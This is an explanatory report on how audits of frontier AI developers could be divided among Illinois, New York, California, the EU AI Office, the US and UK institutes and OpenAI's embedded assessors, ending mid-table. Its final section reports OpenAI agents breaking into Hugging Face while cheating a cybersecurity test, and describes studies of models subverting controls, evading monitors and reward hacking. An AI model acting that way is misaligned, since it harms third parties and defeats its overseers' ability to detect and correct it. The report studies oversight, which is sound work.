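# Dividing the audit of frontier AI developers among several bodies on a staggered schedule

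## What does it mean to divide the audit of an AI developer?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several laws set the threshold at a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and some add a revenue threshold for "large" developers. Only a few companies meet these criteria. The public bears much of the risk and sees very little of the work, so outsiders want to check these companies much as they check banks and makers of medical devices. Several bodies are now starting to check them at about the same time, under different laws and contracts.

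Dividing the audit of an AI developer means deciding which body checks what. Several bodies have or will have a role in checking OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Illinois will require it to hire an independent auditor every year, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that this goes further than the AI laws of California and New York. In New York, the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, is responsible for setting rules for frontier AI safety and incident reporting, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The European Union's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. OpenAI has also invited four research organisations to work inside the company, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

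Dividing the audit of an AI developer means deciding in advance which body checks which part of the company, when, and who steps in if that body fails to do it. Suppose OpenAI guards its unreleased models badly and no one has made these decisions. The Illinois auditor might investigate, or might consider the problem outside the compliance questions in its contract. New York might assume that Illinois is handling it, and an invited assessor that studies model behaviour would have little reason to look at server permissions. Alternatively, four teams might ask the same engineers for the same access logs in the same month.

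### Audit, examination and evaluation

An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a report. The Illinois act requires an audit. An examination is a check that a public authority carries out under its own legal powers, as New York officials would if they demanded OpenAI's records under a statute. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and it may be one part of an audit. Two weeks spent trying to get a model to write working exploit code is an evaluation, whoever does it. Assessors are private organisations that carry out audits or evaluations.

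Public bodies conduct some examinations, but not all. Government staff at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have evaluated models before release, and developers took part voluntarily.

Not every regulatory duty involves an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the California and New York laws and parts of the EU AI Act mostly require developers to assess their own risks and disclose the results, while Illinois adds independent verification. An authority that files a developer's self-assessment has not yet checked anything.

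*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "audit" more strictly. A third party must verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". ("Evaluation" here is broader than the evaluation described above, because it includes measurements of the company as well as the model.) Most of the work assessors did up to the end of 2025 does not meet this definition, since most of them had only the access of an ordinary user. The paper does count one review of an Anthropic risk report, by the non-profit AI model tester METR, as among the first audits at the paper's lowest level.

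### Ways of dividing the work

Auditing bodies can divide the work of checking frontier AI developers in several ways, and any real plan would probably combine some of them. The examples are hypothetical.

- By subject: one body takes information security and another takes incident reporting.
- By time: two state regulators alternate, one auditing a developer in odd years and the other in even years.
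- By jurisdiction or legal entity: the AI Office checks the subsidiary that offers the models in Europe, and an American state checks the parent company that trains them.
- By developer: one authority leads on OpenAI for everybody, another on Anthropic.
- By reliance: New York reads the Illinois auditor's report and accepts it in place of an audit of its own.

Division by subject already exists on a small scale among the assessors OpenAI has invited. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will look for models that work covertly against their developers, and Transluce for what OpenAI's own alignment tests miss.

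Staggering the audit dates is a separate choice from dividing the work. Suppose three bodies each visit a developer once a year, and the audit covers security, safety testing and incident reporting. Each body could check all three areas, or each could take a different one. With either arrangement, the bodies could all start in January, or they could start in January, May and September.

| | All start in January | Starts four months apart |
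|---|---|---|
| Every body checks every area | 9 area checks a year; each area waits 12 months | 9 area checks a year; each area waits 4 months |
| Each body checks one area | 3 area checks a year; each area waits 12 months | 3 area checks a year; each area waits 12 months |

Dividing the subjects among the bodies cuts the work from nine checks to three. Staggering the visits then spreads the load on the developer's staff and puts an outsider on site at three points in the year, but each area still goes a year between checks. If *n* bodies each visit every *T* months, staggering shortens the gap between checks of an area to *T/n* only if all of them check that area. With the subjects divided, the gap stays at *T*. An alternating schedule, in which the bodies swap areas each year, gives each area a new team every year but still leaves twelve months between checks.

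Even if a different body arrives every quarter, security can go unexamined for most of the year when only one of them covers it. That gap matters because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it.

### What there is to divide

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes the work of an audit fairly fully. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI and cofounded AVERI, a non-profit think tank that promotes such audits. Its other authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later invited in. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists the think tank's funders, which include an AI insurance company and some current and former employees of frontier developers. No donor provides a majority of the funding.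 Many of these people stand to do more business if audits spread, which is a reason for some caution about the paper's view of how much audits are needed, but less so about its account of what an audit would have to contain.

The paper sorts the risks into four areas. Intentional misuse covers people who use a model for cyberattacks, weapons, fraud and the like. Unintended system behaviour covers model actions that neither the developer nor the user wanted, such as deleting critical files. Information security covers sabotage and the theft of the model or user data. The last area, emergent social phenomena, covers harms that arise from the relation between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. Brundage and colleagues reviewed 300 recent entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that these areas covered all of them except cases that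 did no great harm or did not involve frontier AI.

The law covers these areas unevenly. According to the paper's comparison, the California and New York acts cover information security fully, misuse and unintended behaviour in part, and emergent social phenomena not at all. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the first three fully and the last in part. If each authority checked only what its own law covers, the EU would only partly examine whether a chatbot fosters dependence in its users, and California and New York would not examine it at all.

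The audit could also be divided by what auditors examine. On this account, they need to look at models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, meaning who decides what and whether staff follow the rules. Applying these three categories to each of the four risk areas gives twelve combinations, and a division by subject could follow either the categories or the risk areas.

Brundage and colleagues would prefer that someone examine the whole grid. They worry about what they call an abstraction error, in which a finding is right about one component but wrong about the company. They describe four ways this can happen. An auditor may pass the flagship product without seeing a riskier internal model. The developer may loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit, so that the same model behaves differently. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination, as when a model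 that refuses harmful requests in a chat window carries them out inside an agent, a program that chains many steps together. Or a company may protect its public service well but its training infrastructure poorly.

The last case shows the problem with dividing an audit carelessly. One body tests the filters against misuse and finds them sound. Another reports separately that an intruder could copy the model. Anyone who steals the model can run it without the filters, so the first finding is worth much less than it seems, even though neither report contains a mistake. Somebody has to read both reports to see this. The argument rests on reasoning about how these companies work, not on a count of audits that failed this way, but the reasoning is hard to fault.

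The paper allows fieldwork to be divided if a lead auditor puts the evidence together. It permits audits of a single domain, so long as the audits together cover everything, and mentions splitting an audit among separate teams as one way to protect trade secrets.

The amount of work also depends on how sure the reader of the report wants to be. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

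| Level | Duration | Access | Who audits | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some safeguards off; a little internal information | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems; internal safety documents; records of computing use; staff interviews | Accredited organisations under a lead auditor | $1 million or more |
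| AAL-3, high | Several years | A full view of all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Several accredited auditors on long engagements | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

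At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, it relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself but still assumes the company is not deceiving it. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, and AAL-4 is for a company that would cheat at every opportunity. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if there was investment in common methods. That forecast looks optimistic, because Krywko still found no standard for a rigorous audit in September 2026 (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

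If one body checks security at AAL-2 and another checks misuse at AAL-1, the two audits together do not give an AAL-2 view of the company. The top level calls for several teams, independent of one another, to check the same things. This overlap is deliberate, because the second team guards against the failure or corruption of the first.

### One auditor or several?

The most practical reason for having several auditing bodies is expertise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team must include every role found on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. Few organisations can supply specialists in biological weapons, network security, machine learning and corporate governance.

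Separate legal powers are a different sort of reason to divide the audit, because a body cannot gain them by hiring. A private auditor in Illinois cannot exercise the powers of the AI Office, and the AI Office cannot carry out a duty under New York law. Brundage and colleagues think governments will probably have to take part in audits at the highest assurance level, for enforcement and access to national security information.

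An auditor can also become financially dependent on the companies it audits. The failures of Enron and Wirecard showed what can happen when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients. Other fields consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its annual fees, and there are so few frontier developers that an AI auditor could easily pass that threshold. Auditors can become too familiar with a company's staff as well. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, calls seating auditors among the company's employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

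I would not expect numbers alone to cure this, and neither would OpenAI's critics.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for setting different terms for each of its four assessors, with very different amounts of time and access. In many cases, the article adds, OpenAI also approves the assessors' team members and chooses which staff they may meet. Four auditors on those terms may be no more independent than one, since who picks and pays them matters more than how many there are.

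One argument for a single auditor, as explained above, is that it can see the whole developer. Another is that it is clear who is to blame when an audit fails. Brundage and colleagues prefer an arrangement in which a lead auditor hires specialists and is responsible for the scope, the conclusions and the report. They distinguish this from a consortium, where two or more organisations work jointly and none of them leads. If a failure falls between the remits of two consortium members, each can correctly say that it was outside its own remit.

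A single audit is probably cheaper as well. By the paper's estimates, four AAL-1 audits would cost between $1.2 million and $2.4 million, which is in the range of one AAL-2 audit. Together they would still not provide AAL-2 assurance, because each would rely on what the company says. Narrower audits would cost less, and a large developer can afford either. Qualified people are harder to find than the money, and four teams would take up more of their time because each team has to learn how the company works.

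For private assessors, a lead auditor with specialist subcontractors seems the better arrangement because it keeps most of the expertise and accountability. This arrangement is harder to apply to public authorities. New York's regulator cannot become a subcontractor to a firm in Chicago, and the AI Office will not let an American state sign its conclusions. A lead authority could plan the visits, collect the reports and look for gaps between them, while each authority made its own decisions. This would require a written agreement on who does which work and who must step in if an authority fails to do its share.

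### Has anyone agreed on a division?

News coverage up to late November 2026 shows no adopted agreement to divide frontier AI audits among public bodies, but the American and British institutes and the AI Office could still have a working understanding that none of them has announced.

Existing arrangements do not divide the audit. The White House accord of September 2026 commits six companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it is voluntary, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and names no auditors. Bills in Congress would require independent audits, but Tam, in *United States*, notes that none has become law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes something closer to reliance. California, New York and Illinois let developers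 meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. Those clauses concern which rules a developer must follow, and an authority could accept the federal rule and still want its own check on whether the developer obeys it.

The closest proposal is in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), which suggests that New York pass confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already have. Shared reports would at least let one authority see what another already knows before it plans its own audit.

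## Who can audit or examine frontier AI developers today?

Of the American, British and EU bodies that deal with frontier developers, only the EU's AI Office can use an AI law to make a developer open a model for testing. Illinois will require a private audit from 2028. California and New York collect documents, and the American and British AI institutes test models that developers agree to show them. A plan for dividing the audit has to start from these powers, because a body cannot take on an area it has no right to examine.

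### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, applies its audit duty to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, must have exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later, a developer must hire a third party every year to perform an independent audit. A company whose revenue first exceeds the threshold in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and have until 1 April to comply.

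The Act sets a date for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the audit, and it does not specify what period the audit must cover. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework also begins on 1 January 2028. An auditor who started that month would have only a few weeks of conduct to examine, so the first substantial report may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The audit is narrower than some summaries suggest. Cooley and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) both describe it as a check of compliance with the whole Act. The text orders an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which is Section 10. That section contains four main duties:

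- to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to follow it;
- to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model;
- to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models the developer uses internally;
- to make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework.

The auditor has no duty to check compliance with the rules on incident reporting (Section 15), registration (Section 18) or whistleblower protection (Section 20). The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor can see whether staff followed that procedure, but has no duty to check whether the company told the state within the 72-hour limit. Oddly, Illinois will accept a federal law in place of its own only if that law requires audits of incident reporting as well.

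The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and risks from internal use. The developer decides what to promise under each. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit "relatively modest" because the auditor verifies that a company kept its own commitments and does not judge what the model can do or whether the safeguards are adequate. Suppose a framework promises fifty test questions about biological weapons for every new model. The auditor checks that someone asked fifty questions, so the company can pass even if five hundred were needed.

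Vague promises make this worse. In several published frameworks, for example, the company says it "may" seek outside expertise, and the NYU centre points out that no one can meaningfully audit such statements. A company that promises little is less likely to fail its audit, but it must also publish the framework where customers and legislators can read it.

### Who may do the audit, and with what access

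The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", cap the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client, or require developers to change auditors after a set number of years. A small auditor that earned half its income from one developer would not clearly break the rule on financial interests.

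An auditor does not need a licence either. It needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so a large accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that has a settled meaning in accounting but not yet in frontier AI. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates in the short term, because accountants may lack the AI expertise, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires.

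Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress used this shortage to argue against the bill. Representative Daniel Didech, its chief sponsor in the House, answered that boutique firms and the large accounting firms could do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The NYU centre thinks the delay until 2028 leaves enough time. It may, but the Act doesn't assign anyone to write the missing standard. The centre suggests that the state agency in charge issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, which would be an easy way to start.

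The Illinois General Assembly gave the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer may restrict note-taking, forbid copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The Act does not mention testing a model or interviewing staff. An auditor who wants to do either will have to argue that a model counts as "materials" or secure the right in the contract.

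If these security rules bar the auditor from taking notes out of the building, it cannot show its evidence to the AI Office or to New York. A second body sharing the work would then have to accept the auditor's conclusion on trust or repeat the check.

The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, make recommendations, and assess internal controls in detail. It must also name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the method and the kind of information reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The Act does not define "internal controls". Latham & Watkins expect auditors to look at whether a senior person has the authority and resources to carry out the framework, and suggest that companies document board oversight and how staff escalate incidents.

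A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the Illinois attorney general can sue. An auditor's finding of a material deviation would be useful to the attorney general, and Cooley warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators". The warning is fair, but it is less clear how much of the reports officials receive.

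### Can Illinois officials read the unredacted report?

Law firms have described the state's access to the audit report differently. Cooley tells clients that the developer must provide "the audit report" to the state, without mentioning redactions at that point. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to an unredacted copy.

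DLA Piper is right. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. Both offices can also get access to the report on request, but again "with redactions". The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to explain the redactions only as far as those same concerns permit.

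The first Senate amendment in Illinois was stronger and would have given officials the report on request, "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". The second let the developer make its own redactions instead, moved the start of audits from 2027 to 2028, and added the rules on competence and financial interests. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the sponsor filed the amendments on 11 and 19 May 2026, and the Senate adopted both on 21 May before passing the bill 52 to 5. The House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May.

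So the final law has stricter rules on who may audit but weaker requirements for sharing the results. Rewind 93.5 reports that the later amendments addressed concerns, including the protection of proprietary information, from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and the emergency management agency. It is unclear from this report who asked for the weaker sharing requirements.

The Act exempts from public records requests "any unredacted version" of an audit report that officials possess, along with the auditor's working papers. The drafters evidently thought that officials might hold such documents. A developer could hand them over voluntarily, or the attorney general could seek them in a lawsuit, and the developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. In an ordinary year, though, officials can insist on little more than what the public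 can read. Findings about weak security are among the most likely to be redacted, so another authority that relied on the Illinois audit would depend partly on material that Illinois cannot demand.

The agency's other powers mostly let it receive information. It gets incident reports, quarterly summaries of internal-use risks, and an annual disclosure statement that names contacts and major owners. It also charges each large developer a share of the scheme's running costs. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a company that operates without the statement or puts false information in it. The Act does not expressly empower the agency to inspect a developer, test a model or reject an auditor. The agency may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and "appropriate State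 agencies". The list omits regulators in other states and abroad, and the Act has no equivalent clause for audit reports.

### What California and New York may demand

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. The law does not require developers to register or pay a fee, and it does not give the office power to enter premises, order tests or demand the evidence behind a summary. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million.

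New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office will receive incident reports within 72 hours and disclosure statements that large developers renew every two years. Those developers also pay assessments that fund the office. The penalties match those in Illinois.

The published legal comparisons mention no power in RAISE for the department to send examiners into AI developers, as it does with banks. The department can write rules, so it may ask for more information than the statute lists, but that would fall well short of on-site examination. Akerman, writing before the governor signed the Illinois bill, judged that neither California nor New York yet had a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework.

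*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, gives a more favorable account, in which California trusts companies to design their own risk management and "empowers government bodies to verify" what they claim. The two accounts can be reconciled. California can compare a company's statements with its incident reports and with what protected whistleblowers disclose, and it can sue over a false statement, but SB 53 does not let it inspect the companies itself. The report acknowledges that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. One member of the report's writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the office may consider some of its ideas.

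According to the NYU centre, New York initially passed an audit requirement similar to the Illinois one, but it was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the amended act, S.8828, has no such requirement.

New York and California both settled for requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. Latham & Watkins calls this a "self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A developer that rarely uses third parties could comply by saying so.

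### Rules about auditors

Three other state laws concern the people who do audits. None of them obliges a developer to undergo one.

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. It asks the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups, which will set standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft defined these organizations as AI auditors that the agency designates for their demonstrated expertise. The draft covered both checks that a system or model complies with state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". It also relied on a standards commission. The enacted text may differ on any of these points.

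A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. In Virginia, HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation, which might lead to a bill in early 2027. (DLA Piper describes the same task under the number SB 384, apparently the Senate version.) The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, advised legislators on several of these measures, so its account of what they will achieve is a supporter's.

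These laws could still shape the Illinois audit. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so an auditor who reads documents on their premises for an Illinois report would be working in California. Whether the auditor must register there depends on how AB 1405 defines an audit and how far the law reaches. If California's working groups produce a credible standard before 2028, auditors may well treat it as the "generally accepted" standard that Illinois asks for but nobody has yet written. California would then decide who could write a report whose contents Illinois sets. Nobody seems to have planned this division, but it wouldn't be a bad outcome.

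### Federal testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, CAISI evaluates models to inform policymakers and works with some developers on a voluntary basis for deeper analysis and safety checks. CAISI can evaluate any model that the public can use or download, but it cannot require developers to take part in the deeper work.

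Executive Order 14409, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. An executive order can direct federal agencies to offer a review, but a company that declines a voluntary one breaks no law. The review is best seen as extra capacity that may not be available for a given model.

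The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have the federal government license and oversee verification organisations that large frontier developers would hire to audit them. Khan discussed the proposal in June 2026, and DLA Piper still described it as a discussion draft in July. No federal bill requiring independent audits has since become law.

Whether a federal law preempts (displaces) state law on the same subject matters as much to state regulators as the audit itself. If Congress replaced the Illinois act with a system of licensed auditors, developers would have one national audit and the states would lose their say in it. Preemption without a replacement would end the only frontier AI audit that any American statute requires, possibly before the first report. State authorities that sign agreements with one another before 2028 need provisions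 for both cases.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a more elaborate federal system. The government would carry out the main examinations, accredit private verifiers and, in the last phase, assign one verifier to each risk domain. The proposal, which has no legal force, is about as close as any American one has come to officially dividing audits by subject.

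### The European Union

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act places heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes once training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. A company can therefore answer to the AI Office for a model that falls below Illinois's threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds such disagreements over definitions and scope between countries and among American states, and warns that these details have stalled legislation before.

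The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. They work in steps.

1. Under Article 91, it can require documents and information from the developer.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if those documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or in order to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states sit. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.
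3. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the fine could reach $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

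The AI Office can draw on outside expertise. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including members of its scientific advisory panel, to evaluate a model on its behalf, and an alert from that panel can also prompt an evaluation. A European examination could therefore use some of the same scarce specialists as the Illinois audit. In Europe, a public authority would choose them, and they would work for it and be supported by the Commission's power of access.

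Nothing in these articles obliges the AI Office to evaluate each developer every year, or ever. Its powers suit a body that investigates when something looks wrong, so it needs to hear about incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that it may not. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, but the scope of that duty depends heavily on how "serious incident" is defined. OpenAI did not report an incident at RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May 2026, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. The institute attributes this at least partly to legal uncertainty about what the duty covers. Two cases cannot show how often incidents go unreported, but an office that relies on signs of trouble would want to know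 about incidents like these.

National authorities supervise AI systems, meaning products and services that contain a model, while the AI Office supervises the model itself. If a French bank builds a loan-scoring tool on a GPT model, a national authority checks the tool and the AI Office deals with OpenAI about the model. Where one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office can supervise both. A national authority that cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. This is one of the few places in AI law where legislators have specified which of two authorities approaches the developer.

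The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds private evaluators. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their systemic-risk models, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could apply often because qualified evaluators are scarce. The developer appoints the evaluators and reports on the results to the AI Office, whereas the full Illinois report does not go to a public authority.

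### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models by agreement with their developers. It has no statutory right to test them. The developer decides which version to provide, how early, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. The institute shares its findings with the developer and publishes some of them.

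A plan should still include the institute, because an invited government team can examine a model before release, when a warning is most useful, whereas the Illinois auditor may arrive months afterwards. But the developer can withdraw the invitation, so a plan cannot make such a team the only body responsible for an audit area. Another body with legal powers, or at least a binding contract, must have the duty to take over if that happens.

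### Where the checks overlap, and where none reaches

The overlap is clearest in incident reporting. A single serious incident could require a developer to report to Illinois and New York within 72 hours, to California within 15 days, and to the AI Office. All four would receive reports of the same incident, but no one would be routinely responsible for finding incidents that the developer had failed to report.

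Model testing can also overlap before a big release, when CAISI, the UK institute, the Code's outside evaluators and any assessors the company has invited could all test the same model for the same dangers. Some of that repetition is useful. But no authority has to test every new model, so a less prominent release could get very little attention.

Theft of a model shows how uneven the coverage is. Suppose that in March 2028 an intruder copies the weights of OpenAI's newest model and nobody gets hurt. Illinois and California count unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so OpenAI would not have to report the theft to either state. Under the EU's Code, a signatory must report such a serious security breach to the AI Office within five days. The Illinois auditor might later examine whether staff had followed the security practices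 in the framework, but the company could redact the auditor's finding on cybersecurity grounds.

Several subjects fall outside every mandatory, regular check:

- Whether safeguards are strong enough. The Illinois auditor compares conduct with the developer's own promises. The AI Office can go further, but only when it decides to.
- Whether the developer reported every incident it should have.
- Whether a developer keeps its promises to whistleblowers, which Illinois puts into law but leaves out of the audit.
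- Emotional dependence and other gradual harms to users. Illinois, like California and New York, limits "catastrophic risk" to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, which no American law requires to have an audit.

Until January 2028, no developer in the United States has a statutory duty to undergo an audit of any of these matters.

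| Body | Legal power | Subject | Frequency | Who sees the result | Main overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditor under Illinois SB 315 | Access to necessary materials, from 2028 | Section 10: framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, truthful statements | Yearly | Developer in full; officials and public with redactions | AI Office, on risk management and security |
| Illinois agency and attorney general | Receive filings and charge costs; attorney general can sue | Incidents, internal-use risk, ownership | 72 hours; every 3 months; yearly | Officials; anonymised yearly report from 2029 | California, New York and AI Office, on incidents |
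| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives filings; attorney general can sue | Incidents, internal-use risk | 15 days; every 3 months | Officials; anonymised yearly report | Illinois, New York and AI Office, on incidents |
| New York Department of Financial Services office | Receives filings, writes rules, charges assessments, from 2027 | Incidents, ownership and contacts | 72 hours; every 2 years | Officials | Illinois, California and AI Office, on incidents |
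| EU AI Office | Can demand documents, model access and changes; Commission can fine | General-purpose models, especially systemic risk | No fixed interval | Commission, under confidentiality rules | Every body that tests models or receives incident reports |
| Outside evaluators under the EU Code | None; developer appoints them | Systemic risks of a model | For new models, with exceptions | Developer and AI Office | CAISI and UK institute, on model tests |
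| CAISI | None; developer consents | Model capabilities and safety | By agreement | Developer and US government; public in part | UK institute and Code evaluators, on model tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | None; developer consents | Model capabilities and safeguards | By agreement | Developer and UK government; public in part | CAISI and Code evaluators, on model tests |

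## How can audit work be divided by subject?

OpenAI has given each of its four invited assessors a separate subject. For decades, French companies have had two accounting firms split the audit of one set of accounts and both sign the opinion. The two arrangements would have similar work plans, but they differ in who is responsible for the whole audit.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Outside testers used to see most models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may do damage while the company is still using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs. Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts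 AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo argues that the problem arose too early in development for a test of the finished model to have caught it.

The agreements of November 2026 therefore let assessors look at training and internal use. Apollo has the most closely specified job. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. They will test four claims:

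1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If they did, their reasoning would give them away.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record from internal use proves little if nobody could have spotted an attempt. It makes sense for one team to check both.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's plan to spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which measure whether a model behaves as intended. Transluce wants to know how well these evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly.

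METR's part is less settled. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI on two assessments that the company "intends" to conduct. The first would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training that rewards a model for good results), including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR would set its own priorities within that run. The second would test the monitors themselves, under an agreement that OpenAI describes as preliminary.

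Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems right. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining may reflect well on Goodfire's motives, but it is odd for an independent auditor to assess a company that might want to buy it.

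| Assessor | Subject | Staff and time | Access | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
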